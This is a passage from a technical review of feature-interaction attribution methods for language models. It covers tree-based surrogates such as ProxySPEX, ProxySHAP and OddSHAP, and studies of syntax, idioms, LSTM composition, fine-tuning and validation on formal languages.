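2. Train boosted trees on the scores. Cross-validation, which tests each version on masks held out of its training, chooses the number of trees (500 to 5,000) and their depth (3, 5 or unlimited).
3. Compute the trees' Fourier coefficients and keep the largest, about 200 in the experiments.
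4. Optionally, fit the values of these coefficients again by regression on the same scores, and use the new values if they lower the cross-validation error.

The third step works upwards from the leaves. A leaf has a single coefficient, its predicted score, which belongs to the empty set. At a split on word i, each coefficient comes from the two branches below:

$$F(T)=\tfrac12\big[F_{\text{hidden}}(T)+F_{\text{kept}}(T)\big],\qquad F(T\cup\{i\})=\tfrac12\big[F_{\text{hidden}}(T)-F_{\text{kept}}(T)\big]$$

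Here T is any group that appears in either branch, and a coefficient missing from one branch counts as zero there.

Suppose the tree splits on "never" first and then on "fails". In the branch that hides "never", the leaves are 0 without "fails" and −1.5 with it. Half their sum is −0.75, and half their difference is 0.75. In the branch that keeps "never", the leaves are −1 and 2, which give 0.5 and −1.5. The split on "never" then combines the branches:

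| Group | Branch that hides "never" | Branch that keeps "never" | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | −0.75 | 0.5 | (−0.75 + 0.5)/2 | −0.125 |
| "never" | −0.75 | 0.5 | (−0.75 − 0.5)/2 | −0.625 |
| "fails" | 0.75 | −1.5 | (0.75 − 1.5)/2 | −0.375 |
| "never" and "fails" | 0.75 | −1.5 | (0.75 + 1.5)/2 | 1.125 |

These are the same four coefficients that the definition gives. For a sum of trees, ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients of the individual trees. The result is exact for the trees, so any error comes from inaccuracies in the trees' predictions of the language model's outputs and from the coefficients that ProxySPEX discards in the third step.

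### How many queries it takes

Butler and colleagues used α·n·log₂ n masks for a text with n features, with α set to 2, 4, 6 or 8. For 256 words, that is 4,096 to 16,384 queries, which take about 41 to 164 seconds at 100 queries a second. The table compares these budgets with SPEX's at the settings Kang and colleagues used.

| Words | ProxySPEX, α = 2 | ProxySPEX, α = 8 | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
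| 100 | 1,329 | 5,315 | 31,488 |
| 256 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 35,328 |
| 1,000 | 19,932 | 79,726 | 43,008 |

The ProxySPEX budgets grow slightly faster than the length of the text, while the SPEX budget barely grows. At 1,000 words, the largest ProxySPEX budget is nearly twice that of SPEX. But the formula is a rule of thumb from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, and it assumes that the number of large coefficients grows in proportion to n. SPEX's surrogates for film reviews got smaller as the reviews got longer, so long texts may need fewer masks than the formula gives.

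The claim that ProxySPEX needs about ten times fewer queries than SPEX comes from comparing how quickly their faithfulness rises on film reviews and captioned images. There is no such measurement for a model that writes text. On the two question-answering sets, the budgets were too small for SPEX to do better than LASSO, so these results can't show how many queries SPEX would have needed to match ProxySPEX.

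The saving in running time was smaller. ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX on DistilBERT and about five times as fast on the larger CLIP. Training the trees is a step SPEX doesn't have, but the time it adds matters less when each query takes longer.

### Faithfulness compared with a linear fit

The main experiment used 20 film reviews of 256 to 512 words, 50 HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences, 50 DROP questions with 256 to 512 words, and 50 captioned images with 60 to 85 features. The features of each captioned image were 48 image patches and the words of the caption. Every surrogate had to predict the scores of 1,000 new random masks per input.

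ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, averaged over the datasets, and the gap widened with more masks. LASSO has only one weight per feature, so its faithfulness levels off once it has enough masks to estimate those weights. The trees kept improving when trained on the same masks. Because they were tested on new masks, this is good evidence that they were learning real interactions and not noise.

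For the two question-answering sets, the paper's main text names Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but its appendix names Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so it's unclear which model these results describe.

Butler and colleagues also repeated the removal test. ProxySPEX uses an integer program, an optimization over yes-or-no choices, to find the best set of features to remove. Each AND term gets a variable that can be "yes" only if the mask keeps every feature in that term. Removing the chosen features changed the model's output over 20% more than removing those chosen by marginal methods.

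The same algorithm found interactions among the training images of a classifier and among the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B. But finding important heads doesn't always require modeling interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) used a linear method to find the five heads that mattered most for mathematics in the same Llama model. With 300 evaluations across all 1,024 heads, the method performed about as well as ProxySPEX did with 500 evaluations across 96 heads. However, Butler and colleagues had used 5,000 evaluations for 96 heads, ten times as many as ProxySPEX had in this comparison.

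### Interactions without smaller traces

Greedy trees struggle when a group has a large coefficient but its subsets don't. Butler and colleagues found that boosted trees did poorly on an artificial function made of ten parity terms, each on five randomly chosen features, with no lower-order terms. SPEX was designed for functions like this one, and its decoder identifies each group without relying on the group's subsets.

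A double negative such as "It is not true that she did not pay" is a small example of the problem. Suppose a model gives a score of 1 for "she paid" and −1 for the opposite. If it handles both negations perfectly, hiding either "not" changes the score from 1 to −1, and hiding both changes it back to 1. The pair has a Fourier coefficient of 1, and each "not" alone has a coefficient of 0. Splitting on one "not" would help expose the interaction, but both branches have the same average score, so the split offers no immediate gain to a greedy procedure. The interaction in "never fails" is easier to find because the two words have unequal, partial effects.

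The AND of ten facts, which SPEX is likely to miss, is also hard to learn with a tree. Only about 16 of 16,384 random masks keep all ten facts, and splitting on any one fact changes the average score by 0.002, which the effects of other words could easily hide.

### Interaction indices straight from the leaves

Users can convert ProxySPEX's Fourier coefficients into Shapley or Banzhaf interaction indices, but a tree of depth d can have on the order of 4ᵈ coefficients, or about a million at depth 10. Discarding the small coefficients keeps the calculation manageable but makes the indices less accurate. ProxySHAP, by Thies and colleagues, computes the indices directly from the tree's leaves, and a tree of depth 10 has at most 1,024 leaves.

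A mask reaches a given leaf only if it keeps one set of words and hides another. Let leaf j predict the score cⱼ, with k kept words and h hidden words on its path. If u of the hidden words belong to a group T, the interaction index of T is

$$I(T)=\sum_{j}c_j\,\lambda_j,\qquad \lambda_j=\sum_{i=0}^{h-u}(-1)^{u+i}\binom{h-u}{i}\,q(k+u+i)$$

The first sum covers only leaves whose path includes every word in T. The function q(t) is the fraction of a t-word AND term assigned to T under the chosen index. Only q depends on this choice. It is 1/(t − |T| + 1) for the Shapley interaction index and 1/2^(t−|T|) for the Banzhaf index.

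For "never fails", the two indices give each leaf the same weight:

| Leaf | Score | Weight for "never" | Weight for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither word kept | 0 | −1/2 | 1 |
| only "never" kept | −1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| only "fails" kept | −1.5 | −1/2 | −1 |
| both kept | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Sum of score × weight | | 1.25 | 4.5 |

The sums match the Shapley value of "never" and the interaction of the pair.

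If no path in any tree includes every word of a group, the group's interaction is exactly zero, so the method can skip it. In timing tests on nine datasets, this calculation was between twice and more than 10,000 times as fast as one using Fourier coefficients, except for third-order interactions in trees of depth 3, where the Fourier calculation was sometimes slightly faster.

### Correcting the trees' errors

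Exact indices for the trees are still only approximate for the language model. ProxySHAP can estimate the difference, because the index of a sum is the sum of the indices:

$$I_f(T)=I_{\text{trees}}(T)+I_{f-\text{trees}}(T)$$

ProxySHAP computes the first term from the trees' leaves. To estimate the second, it takes the trees' error on each mask it has queried and applies the sampling estimate from SHAP-IQ to these errors instead of to the scores. If the trees fit well, the errors are small and so is the noise. Once the queries cover every mask, this correction makes the result exact, while the trees alone could still leave some error.

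The Shapley interaction index gives a lot of weight to masks that a random sample almost never includes. ProxySHAP first draws the number of words to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks a mask of that size. For a given pair in a 100-word text, the mask that keeps only those two words turns up about once in 500,000 draws, but the index gives it a weight of 1/99. To compensate, the estimate multiplies the trees' error on that mask by 5,050 when it appears. For a group of three words, the multiplier is 166,650.

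The correction is therefore very noisy for large groups in long texts. For groups of k ≥ 2 words, Thies and colleagues prove a bound on its variance that is proportional to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of masks. The proof assumes that the trees were trained on different masks from those used for the correction. In practice, ProxySHAP uses the same masks for both steps, which gave better results than splitting them.

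Their rule of thumb is to use the correction for inputs with fewer than 30 features, and for larger inputs only when the number of masks is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. In their tests, the correction improved estimates of pairwise Shapley interactions for up to 90 features given enough queries, but it made estimates of third-order interactions worse above 30 features. For pairwise Banzhaf interactions, it stopped helping at about 35 features even with 35,000 queries. For three-word groups in a 256-word review, nᵏ⁻¹ is 65,536, so a user would normally omit the correction and use the trees alone.

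### What the 54 datasets contain

Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets, and it generally had the lowest error. It did better than ProxySPEX when queries were few, and usually better than KernelSHAP-IQ when there were many. KernelSHAP-IQ still did better on some datasets with about 30 features when it had enough queries to estimate every pair.

Only one of the 54 datasets is text, a set of IMDB film reviews classified by DistilBERT, with 14 features per input. Of the others, 46 are tabular, five are image sets and two are sets of molecules. The largest has 1,776 features, but in every dataset with more than 35 features, the model being explained is itself a set of boosted trees. This gives ProxySHAP an obvious advantage, which Thies and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that it also did well on neural networks, but those tests were smaller.

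A separate test on CLIP comes closest to testing long text. It used 200 captioned images with 60 to 72 features per input, about 10 to 30 of which were text tokens. Computing exact interactions wasn't feasible at this size, so the test measured how well each explanation ranked the features. ProxySHAP without the correction did better than both ProxySPEX and an earlier regression method. Adding the correction made ProxySHAP take about ten times as long and didn't improve the results.

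The comparison isn't entirely fair to ProxySPEX, the older method, because Thies and colleagues gave both methods the same trees with standard settings, although ProxySPEX normally tunes its trees. This isolates the effect of computing the indices directly, but it doesn't test ProxySPEX at its best. The two methods also have different aims. Discarding small Fourier coefficients makes a surrogate easier to read and may hardly change its predictions, but the discarded terms can add up when the goal is an exact index.

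In these tests, 2,000 trees of depth 3 did better than the default of 100 trees of depth 6 when there were few queries or many features. Deeper trees became useful as the number of queries grew. A tree of depth 3 can't contain an interaction among more than three words, so the best settings for a small query budget may rule out larger interactions.

### The odd half of a score

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, use the same kind of trees to improve scores for single words. Their method, OddSHAP, is based on the fact that Shapley values depend only on Fourier coefficients of odd order:

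$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\;|T|\text{ odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

For "never", this gives −2 × (−0.625) = 1.25, as before. The pair's coefficient of 1.125 doesn't appear, although it accounts for 70% of the variance.

OddSHAP queries the model on pairs of opposite masks, as Kim and colleagues do in CUBE. OddSHAP takes half the difference between the two scores, which contains only the odd-order terms, whereas CUBE keeps the even-order ones. It then trains boosted trees, uses ProxySPEX to select the largest odd-order groups, and fits a regression on those groups and the single words.

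With about 100 queries per feature, OddSHAP had the best average rank across eight datasets. The only text dataset was again IMDB with DistilBERT and 14 tokens, where an earlier method that corrects a tree model's errors was slightly more accurate.

In the same experiments, a competing method that treats all interactions among five or more features as zero did very well on most of the tree models, but on DistilBERT its average squared error was about 35 times that of OddSHAP. When Fumagalli and colleagues estimated the coefficients with SPEX, they found that groups of more than five features contributed substantially to the variance for DistilBERT and an image transformer, but hardly at all for the tree models. The text excerpts had only 14 tokens, few enough that checking groups of that size is still feasible. These results don't establish how much large groups matter in long prompts, but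 they make a fixed limit on group size harder to defend.

### Slower models and better masks

For large language models, the number of queries matters more than the time spent on the trees. Thies and colleagues simulated query times of up to 100 milliseconds and found that ProxySHAP's speed advantage over ProxySPEX shrank as queries became slower. At 100 milliseconds each, 16,384 queries run one after another take 27 minutes with either method.

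ProxySPEX, ProxySHAP and OddSHAP all choose their masks before training any trees. Butler and colleagues suggest adaptive masks to reduce the number of queries further. For example, trees trained on an early batch could be used to choose which words to vary together in the next one. This wouldn't require exact scores, unlike the adaptive searches for AND terms by Erginbas and colleagues, but the batches would have to run in sequence.

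The experiments with these three tree-based methods used language models with at most 8 billion parameters. Like SPEX, ProxySPEX could run on closed models.

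## What the recovered interactions show about sentence composition

A phrase is compositional when its meaning follows by rule from the meanings of its words and the way grammar joins them. "Slice of cake" is compositional, but "piece of cake", meaning an easy task, is not, because neither "piece" nor "cake" suggests ease.

An interaction score tests only whether the effects of words are additive. Words with no interaction are still composed in the simplest possible way, by addition. A large interaction can mean that the model has memorised an expression that follows no rule, but it can also mean that the model applies a rule of composition. For example, "not" reverses the meaning of the word after it in a regular way, and a model that has learned this rule will have a large interaction between "not" and "good", as the LSTM in the negation experiment did.

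It can also be hard to tell whether a pattern of interactions reflects grammar the model has learned or only which words often occur together in text. Grammatically related words tend to occur together, so a model that had learned only co-occurrence could still have interactions that match a parse tree.

### Grammar and distance

Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, measured pairwise interactions in two small language models, GPT-2 and BERT. GPT-2 is autoregressive: it predicts the next token from those before it. BERT is a masked model and predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides. The inputs were Wikipedia sentences cut to 20 tokens.

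They used the Shapley-Taylor index, but applied it to the model's whole output instead of a single score. This gives a vector Δ(A, B) of interactions between tokens A and B, with one entry for each output. The measure is the length of this vector relative to the length of the output for the full text:

$$\text{STII}(A,B)=\frac{\lVert\Delta(A,B)\rVert}{\lVert f(\text{full text})\rVert}$$

The measure is a length, which is never negative, so it can't distinguish words that reinforce each other from words that are redundant. Singhvi and colleagues also converted the outputs to probabilities before measuring interactions. Almost any pair of words has some interaction on that scale, so only differences between pairs are informative.

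In both models, interactions weakened as the two tokens moved further apart and as the pair moved further from the token being predicted. Singhvi and colleagues conclude that the models treat distant text more like a bag of words, whose effects add up. However, the measure divides by the size of the whole output, not by the size of the two tokens' own effects, so distant tokens may have a small interaction just because they have little influence of any kind.

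To test whether interactions reflect grammar, Singhvi and colleagues used dependency parses, which link each word to the word it modifies. The syntactic distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one link from "questions", two from "asked" and four from "the". They calculated the rank correlation between syntactic distance and interaction separately for each combination of the two positional distances, so that closeness in the text couldn't produce the result.

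For GPT-2, all 15 statistically significant correlations were negative, meaning that grammatically closer tokens tended to interact more. The paper calls this relationship strong, but the correlations were between −0.05 and −0.09, so grammatical distance accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks. For BERT, five of the significant correlations were negative and five were positive.

An earlier version of the study reached the opposite conclusion about the two models. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (2024), Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues reported negative correlations in both, with stronger ones in BERT, and concluded that masked models rely more on syntax. A workshop abstract, *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, had also linked syntax to masked models. The 2024 and 2025 versions used the same two models and text collection, but the earlier one cut sentences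 to 50 tokens instead of 20. Each version offers an explanation for its own result, but the later one doesn't discuss the reversal. Because the effects are so small, the comparison between masked and autoregressive models is best treated as unsettled.

The remaining correlation in GPT-2 could still reflect how often two words occur together, because the experiment didn't control for this. Repeating it on grammatical nonsense sentences, whose syntactically related words rarely appear together in ordinary writing, would help separate the effect of grammar from that of co-occurrence.

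### Idioms and other fixed expressions

The result for idioms is more stable. An automatic tagger marked multiword expressions in the same Wikipedia text as strong or weak. The words in a strong expression, such as "close call", lose their usual meanings. The words in a weak one, such as "near miss", often appear together but keep their meanings.

In both GPT-2 and BERT, tokens from the same expression interacted more than the average pair of tokens the same distance apart. Tokens in strong expressions also interacted more than those in weak ones. The second comparison is more useful because words in both classes often occur together. If co-occurrence alone caused the interactions, a weak expression like "near miss" should score about as high as a strong one like "close call". The classes may still differ in other ways, such as word frequency, and the paper plots the averages without stating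 the size of the difference. The earlier versions also found stronger interactions within idioms, although in the 2024 version GPT-2 showed the effect mainly at longer distances.

Language models split rare words into several tokens. An appendix to that version reports that, in a multilingual masked model tested on English, German and Turkish, tokens from the same word interacted less than other neighbouring tokens. By the reasoning behind the idiom test, they should interact strongly, because these pieces often mean nothing by themselves. Singhvi and colleagues suggest that a missing piece is easy to guess from the rest of the word, so restoring it adds little information. A fixed idiom with an easily guessed word could score low for the same reason, even if the model doesn't build the idiom's meaning from its parts.

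Evidence from inside the network avoids some of these problems with masking. In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) used a modified form of path patching to find the circuits that process idioms in transformers. Certain attention heads were active across many idioms. Processing in earlier layers also made tokens within an idiom attend to each other more strongly. This supports the view that models have some general machinery for idioms, rather than only a separate memory of each one.

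*Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis* (2026) studies how much each word contributes to an idiom's figurative meaning. It compares a model's representation of a sentence containing the idiom with its representation of a figurative paraphrase, then removes one of the idiom's words and compares them again. If that word carries part of the figurative meaning, the two representations should become less similar. This measures single words in context, not their interaction, but it could distinguish an idiom whose words each contribute to the figurative meaning from one whose meaning comes only from the whole phrase.

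A network's internal features can also interact. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *PolySAE* (2026) adds terms for combinations of features, some of which correspond to compound words or technical phrases. GPT-4o mini rated how well each of 70,000 feature pairs matched the concept its two features suggest together. Only 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9. GPT-4o mini also saw passages in which both features were active, so a high rating may partly reflect the phrase in the passage.

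### How an LSTM learns to combine words

None of these studies shows how a model comes to combine words in the first place. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, by Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez, investigates this with a measure based on contextual decomposition. CD gives each set of words a vector β, the part of the hidden state that it attributes to those words. If two sets of words contribute independently, the vector for both together should equal the sum of their separate vectors. Decompositional interdependence (DI) measures how far it differs:

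$$\mathrm{DI}(A,B)=\frac{\lVert\beta(A\cup B)-\beta(A)-\beta(B)\rVert}{\lVert\beta(A\cup B)\rVert}$$

Suppose that β is (1, 0) for one word, (0, 1) for another and (2, 1) for the two together. The separate vectors add up to (1, 1), so the difference is (1, 0), which has length 1. DI divides this by the length of the vector for both words, 2.24, which gives 0.45. Because of this division, a pair doesn't get a low score merely because it has little influence. As Saphra and Lopez acknowledge, DI inherits CD's weakness that a phrase's vector depends partly on the surrounding words.

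They first trained a one-layer LSTM on Wikipedia text and measured DI for word pairs in a collection of parsed English sentences. Among pairs the same number of words apart, DI generally fell as syntactic distance grew. The pattern was clearer for words further apart, and it appeared for both content words, such as nouns and adjectives, and function words, such as determiners and prepositions. The results are plotted averages, with no correlation coefficient to compare with GPT-2's. Predictable phrases might again explain part of the pattern.

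To study learning, Saphra and Lopez created an artificial language, which let them control exactly what the text contained. The text had a million tokens, mostly drawn at random from a vocabulary of 1,000 symbols. It also contained 1,000 instances of one long-distance rule, in which an opening symbol is followed by a fixed number of ordinary symbols and then a closing symbol. The opening and closing symbols act like "either" and "or".

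They called the symbols in between the scaffold, and trained LSTMs on two versions of the language:

- With unfamiliar scaffolds, the sequences between the two symbols appeared only inside the rule.
- With familiar scaffolds, the sequences came from a list of 100 phrases, and each phrase also appeared 1,000 times elsewhere in the text. The LSTM could therefore learn the phrases separately from the rule.

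An LSTM that learns bottom-up should first learn the short phrases between "either" and "or", then use them to build the longer pattern. If it learns the link between the two words directly, those phrases shouldn't matter.

When the test used the same familiar phrases as training, the LSTM trained on them learned to predict the closing symbol sooner than the LSTM trained on unfamiliar scaffolds. On new random sequences, only the LSTM trained on unfamiliar scaffolds learned to predict the symbol reliably.

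Saphra and Lopez used CD to isolate the opening symbol's contribution. They found that the LSTM trained on familiar phrases had learned to connect the two symbols earlier than the other LSTM, even though it appeared to have failed to connect them. Its prediction also depended on the phrase. With scaffolds of eight symbols, its probability for the closing symbol rose substantially as CD included more of the phrase, while in the other LSTM the opening symbol alone was enough for a high probability. DI between the opening symbol and the scaffold was also much higher in the LSTM trained on familiar phrases, and it increased during training.

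The familiar phrases mostly appeared without the closing symbol, so they predicted it less well, and this can't explain why the LSTM learned the rule faster with them. Saphra and Lopez accept another simpler explanation, that random scaffolds may slow learning down because the errors they cause dominate the training signal. But this doesn't explain why the LSTM tied the opening symbol so closely to the familiar phrase, so their case for bottom-up learning depends on DI.

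This experiment gives stronger evidence about the model than the correlations with grammar do, because it tested how changing the text affected learning. However, it used a small LSTM and memorised strings, while real phrases have internal structure and can vary. Saphra and Lopez caution that natural language may behave differently.

The result also shows that "compositional" can mean different things. The LSTM built a long pattern from shorter ones it had already learned, which is composition in one sense. But the pattern was closer to "'either' plus this particular phrase leads to 'or'" than to a general rule, so the LSTM couldn't handle new phrases. Applying a rule to new material is much of what people usually mean by compositionality, and by that standard the LSTM did worse when it learned bottom-up.

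### Combining facts from several sentences

People have marked the sentences needed to answer each HotpotQA question. Kang and colleagues used these marks to check the interactions that SPEX found in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They took each method's r most important groups of sentences, S₁ to S_r, and calculated the average share of each group that belonged to the marked set S*:

$$\text{Recovery@}r=\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{|S^*\cap S_i|}{|S_i|}$$

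If the marked sentences are 4, 9 and 17, the group {4, 9} scores 1, {4, 9, 30} scores 2/3 and {30, 31} scores 0. In a text of 30 sentences, random groups would score 0.1 on average.

With r = 10, SPEX scored higher at every number of masks tested than Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, which were both limited to groups of up to three sentences. SPEX came close to its best score with few masks, while the other two needed many more. Kang and colleagues plot the scores but don't state them in the text.

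The measure gives full credit to a pair of marked sentences even if the answer requires a third. Subsets of a strong group tend to be strong too, so the top ten groups may largely be fragments of one combination. Even a perfect method can't score 1, because three marked sentences can fill only four of the ten places with groups of two or more, or seven if single sentences count. Recovery therefore shows that a method finds the relevant sentences, but is weaker evidence that it finds the exact combination the model uses.

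In one example, a text of 128 sentences, SPEX ranked the three marked sentences as the most important interaction of order three. Such a text has 341,376 groups of three sentences, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But this is a single selected case, and the ranking covers only groups of three, so a pair or a single sentence may have mattered more.

Unlike the correlations with grammar, these results can't easily be explained by words that often occur together, because the sentences come from different Wikipedia articles and the question connects them. If the human marks are a fair standard, which is open to doubt, the agreement suggests that the model draws on the same facts as a person would. It doesn't show how the model connects those facts.

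### The altered trolley problem

Interactions can also help explain a mistake. In the usual trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and pulling a lever would divert it. Kang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on a version in which the trolley is heading away from the people. Pulling the lever has no benefit and might strain a muscle. The model had to say whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true or false. It wrongly answered "False" 92.1% of the time.

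A higher score means the model favours "True" more strongly, so negative effects push it towards the wrong answer. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", and its scores suggested that the final sentence helped the model answer correctly. SPEX found a negative fourth-order interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley", meaning that the four words together pushed the model towards "False" beyond the effects of any smaller group.

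Kang and colleagues note that this combination is typical of the original puzzle and suggest that the model may be overfitted to it. If so, the words trigger the familiar answer, to pull the lever, and the changed direction has no effect.

The interaction fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. These words are also what the question is about, so a model that misunderstood the situation for any other reason might depend on the same four. A better test would vary the wording and the direction separately. The new wording could describe, say, a drifting barge and a rope, with the same choice to make. If the model is overfitted to the familiar puzzle, its answers should look like this:

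| Wording | Heading towards the people | Heading away from the people |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley and lever | "False", the usual answer | "False", a mistake |
| Barge and rope | "False", the usual answer | "True", correct |

If the model made the same mistake with the barge, the problem would be in its reasoning about direction rather than its memory of the puzzle. Changing the statement to "You should pull the lever" would test whether the model tends to answer "False" regardless of the statement. The test would also need many versions of each story, since a single prompt can be unusual for unrelated reasons. Running SPEX on these versions would show whether the four-word interaction appears only with the familiar wording.

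### Adding OR terms

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University uses interactions to study how models change during training. Besides the AND terms of the Möbius expansion, it uses OR terms, which count when the mask keeps at least one word of a group. OR terms naturally describe redundancy. If any one of five words of praise is enough to raise a score by 1, one OR term fully describes the effect, while AND terms alone would need 31 coefficients.

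*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* describes how to find both kinds. For every mask S, the method splits the model's score into two parts, u_and(S) and u_or(S). It then calculates

$$I_{\text{and}}(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|L|}\,u_{\text{and}}(L),\qquad I_{\text{or}}(T)=-\sum_{L\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|L|}\,u_{\text{or}}(N\setminus L)$$

where N is the set of all the words. Many splits are possible, and the method searches for the one that makes the sum of the absolute values of all the terms as small as possible. It then keeps the terms above a threshold.

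For "never fails", the absolute values of the AND terms alone sum to 7. Adding an OR term reduces the sum to 5, but there is more than one way to do it:

| Term | AND only | One solution | Another solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "never" | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "fails" | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| "never" and "fails" | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| "never" or "fails" | none | −1 | −1.5 |
| Sum of absolute values | 7 | 5 | 5 |

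All three columns reproduce the four scores exactly. The last two are equally good by the method's criterion, but "never" has no separate effect in one and a positive effect in the other. Individual AND-OR terms can therefore depend on which solution the search reaches.

Any set of scores can be written exactly as a sum of AND and OR terms. If all the terms are included, their close match with the model's scores therefore follows from algebra, although the paper presents it as proof that the terms are faithful. It is more informative that few of the terms are large, but this depends partly on the search, which is designed to make the terms sparse.

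### What fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on example prompts paired with the desired responses. It sometimes makes a large language model better and sometimes worse. To find out why, Junpeng Zhang and colleagues studied how AND-OR interactions change during fine-tuning.

Researchers fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The data were legal questions, Reddit comments labelled with emotions, and a general set of instructions. For each prompt, they selected a few important words and calculated the interactions that affected the first token of the answer. For example, one interaction among "laws", "of" and "motion" raised a model's score for the next token "acceleration" by 0.41.

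They compared the interactions at each point in training with those before it began. Removed interactions had disappeared, preserved ones had been present throughout, and all the others counted as newly emerged. Two measures then assessed the quality of each group:

- Generalizability is the share of total interaction strength that also appears, with the same sign, in a model of a different architecture fine-tuned on the same data.
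- The uncancelled ratio is the absolute value of the summed effects divided by the sum of their absolute values. Effects of 2, −1.5 and 1 have a ratio of 1.5/4.5, or 33%.

Fine-tuning went through two stages. Most of the interactions that the models lost disappeared in the first stage, which lasted roughly 1,000 steps. These mostly involved many words, hardly ever appeared in the comparison model, and had positive and negative effects that nearly cancelled. The preserved interactions mostly involved few words, and in most cases more than half of their strength generalised. In the second stage, the models acquired many new interactions that resembled the lost ones. The gap between training loss and test loss also grew, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

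Junpeng Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise and strengthens combinations the model already had, while teaching it few reliable new ones. They propose using interactions to decide when to stop fine-tuning. They also checked their conclusion by predicting the answers from one group of interactions at a time. The preserved interactions gave a lower test loss than the removed ones or those that emerged late. This result partly follows from how the groups are defined, because the final model contains the preserved interactions but not the removed ones.

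The second stage is less surprising given the length of the training. Each step used 64 examples, so 1,000 steps cover 64,000, slightly more than the whole set of about 58,000 Reddit comments. The models then continued for up to 30 passes through the same data, so overfitting is to be expected. The short useful stage therefore lasted about one pass through this dataset. The study used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights, so full fine-tuning might behave differently.

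It's also unclear how many of the removed and late interactions were real combinations of words. Errors accumulate in AND terms that contain many words, so small irregularities in the scores can produce a sizeable term. Such terms would have mixed signs and would not appear in another model, like the interactions the paper calls noise. The method allows for irregularities of up to 1% of the full change in score, but larger ones remain. An interaction that briefly falls below the threshold and then returns also counts as newly emerged. Comparing two almost identical versions of a model, saved a few training steps apart, would show how much of the change comes from the measurement.

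The preserved interactions are better evidence about composition because models with different architectures share many of them, so they are unlikely to be specific to one network. But the comparison models were fine-tuned on the same examples, so the agreement may come from what those examples have in common. Testing the interactions on models fine-tuned on different data for the same task would show which combinations are general to the task and which are specific to one set of examples.

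## How to tell whether a recovered interaction is real

An interaction that appears in two different models is unlikely to be a quirk of one network, but the method could still have measured both models wrongly. To check the method, researchers need a model whose interactions they know beforehand. Without one, they can test how well the interactions predict the model's behaviour, or compare them with human judgement.

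### Networks trained on known rules

The logical functions that Zhang and colleagues used have known interactions. But a formula works with any mask, while a trained network may behave oddly when given a blank that was not in its training data. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) therefore trained small networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. Each network learned to distinguish well-formed strings from copies with a small error. The networks classified every training and test string correctly, so they had very probably learned the rules.

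There were three languages:

- Under the identity rule, a string starts with the same symbol twice and continues at random. Only the first two symbols should interact.
- Dyck-2 consists of correctly nested round and square brackets. Each opening bracket should interact with the bracket that closes it.
- In the palindromes, each symbol in the first half determines the symbol in the mirrored position.

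Average relative rank is 1 if every symbol interacts most strongly with its true partner and about 0.5 if the interactions are random. In the table, the number before the slash is the result when a vector of zeros replaced the masked symbols, and the number after it is the best result with any other replacement. The plain Hessian needs no replacement because it uses second derivatives at the original input. Group ablation is the change in score when both symbols are masked together.

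| Method | Identity rule | Dyck-2 | Palindromes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 / 1.00 | 0.68 / 1.00 | 0.45 / 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 / 1.00 | 0.56 / 1.00 | 0.47 / 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.83 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 1.00 | 0.47 / 1.00 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 / 1.00 | 0.47 / 0.55 | 0.36 / 0.72 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 / 1.00 | 0.59 / 0.84 | 0.51 / 0.69 |
| Hessian | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

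These scores are for a one-layer LSTM, and transformers gave similar results. The choice of replacement mattered at least as much as the method. On Dyck-2, the best replacement was a bracket of the other type. Replacing one bracket breaks the string, and replacing its partner as well repairs it. If a well-formed string scores 1 and a broken one 0, a matching pair has an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 in the full string, while any other pair has 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

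But that replacement works only because the experimenters knew the rule. A more general option is to sample replacements that fit the symbols still present, much as SOC does with a language model. With these replacements, the two Shapley-based indices scored about 0.99 on Dyck-2 and 1.00 on palindromes. The languages were small enough that the experimenters could generate every string up to a certain length, so the sampling was far more accurate than it could be for English.

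Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians consistently fail, although both scored 1.00 on the identity rule with one of the replacements. Group ablation got perfect scores, but for "never fails" it gives 2, the combined effect of the two words, instead of their interaction, 4.5. A method can therefore do well on this test by ranking the right pair first, even if it doesn't measure the pair's interaction correctly.

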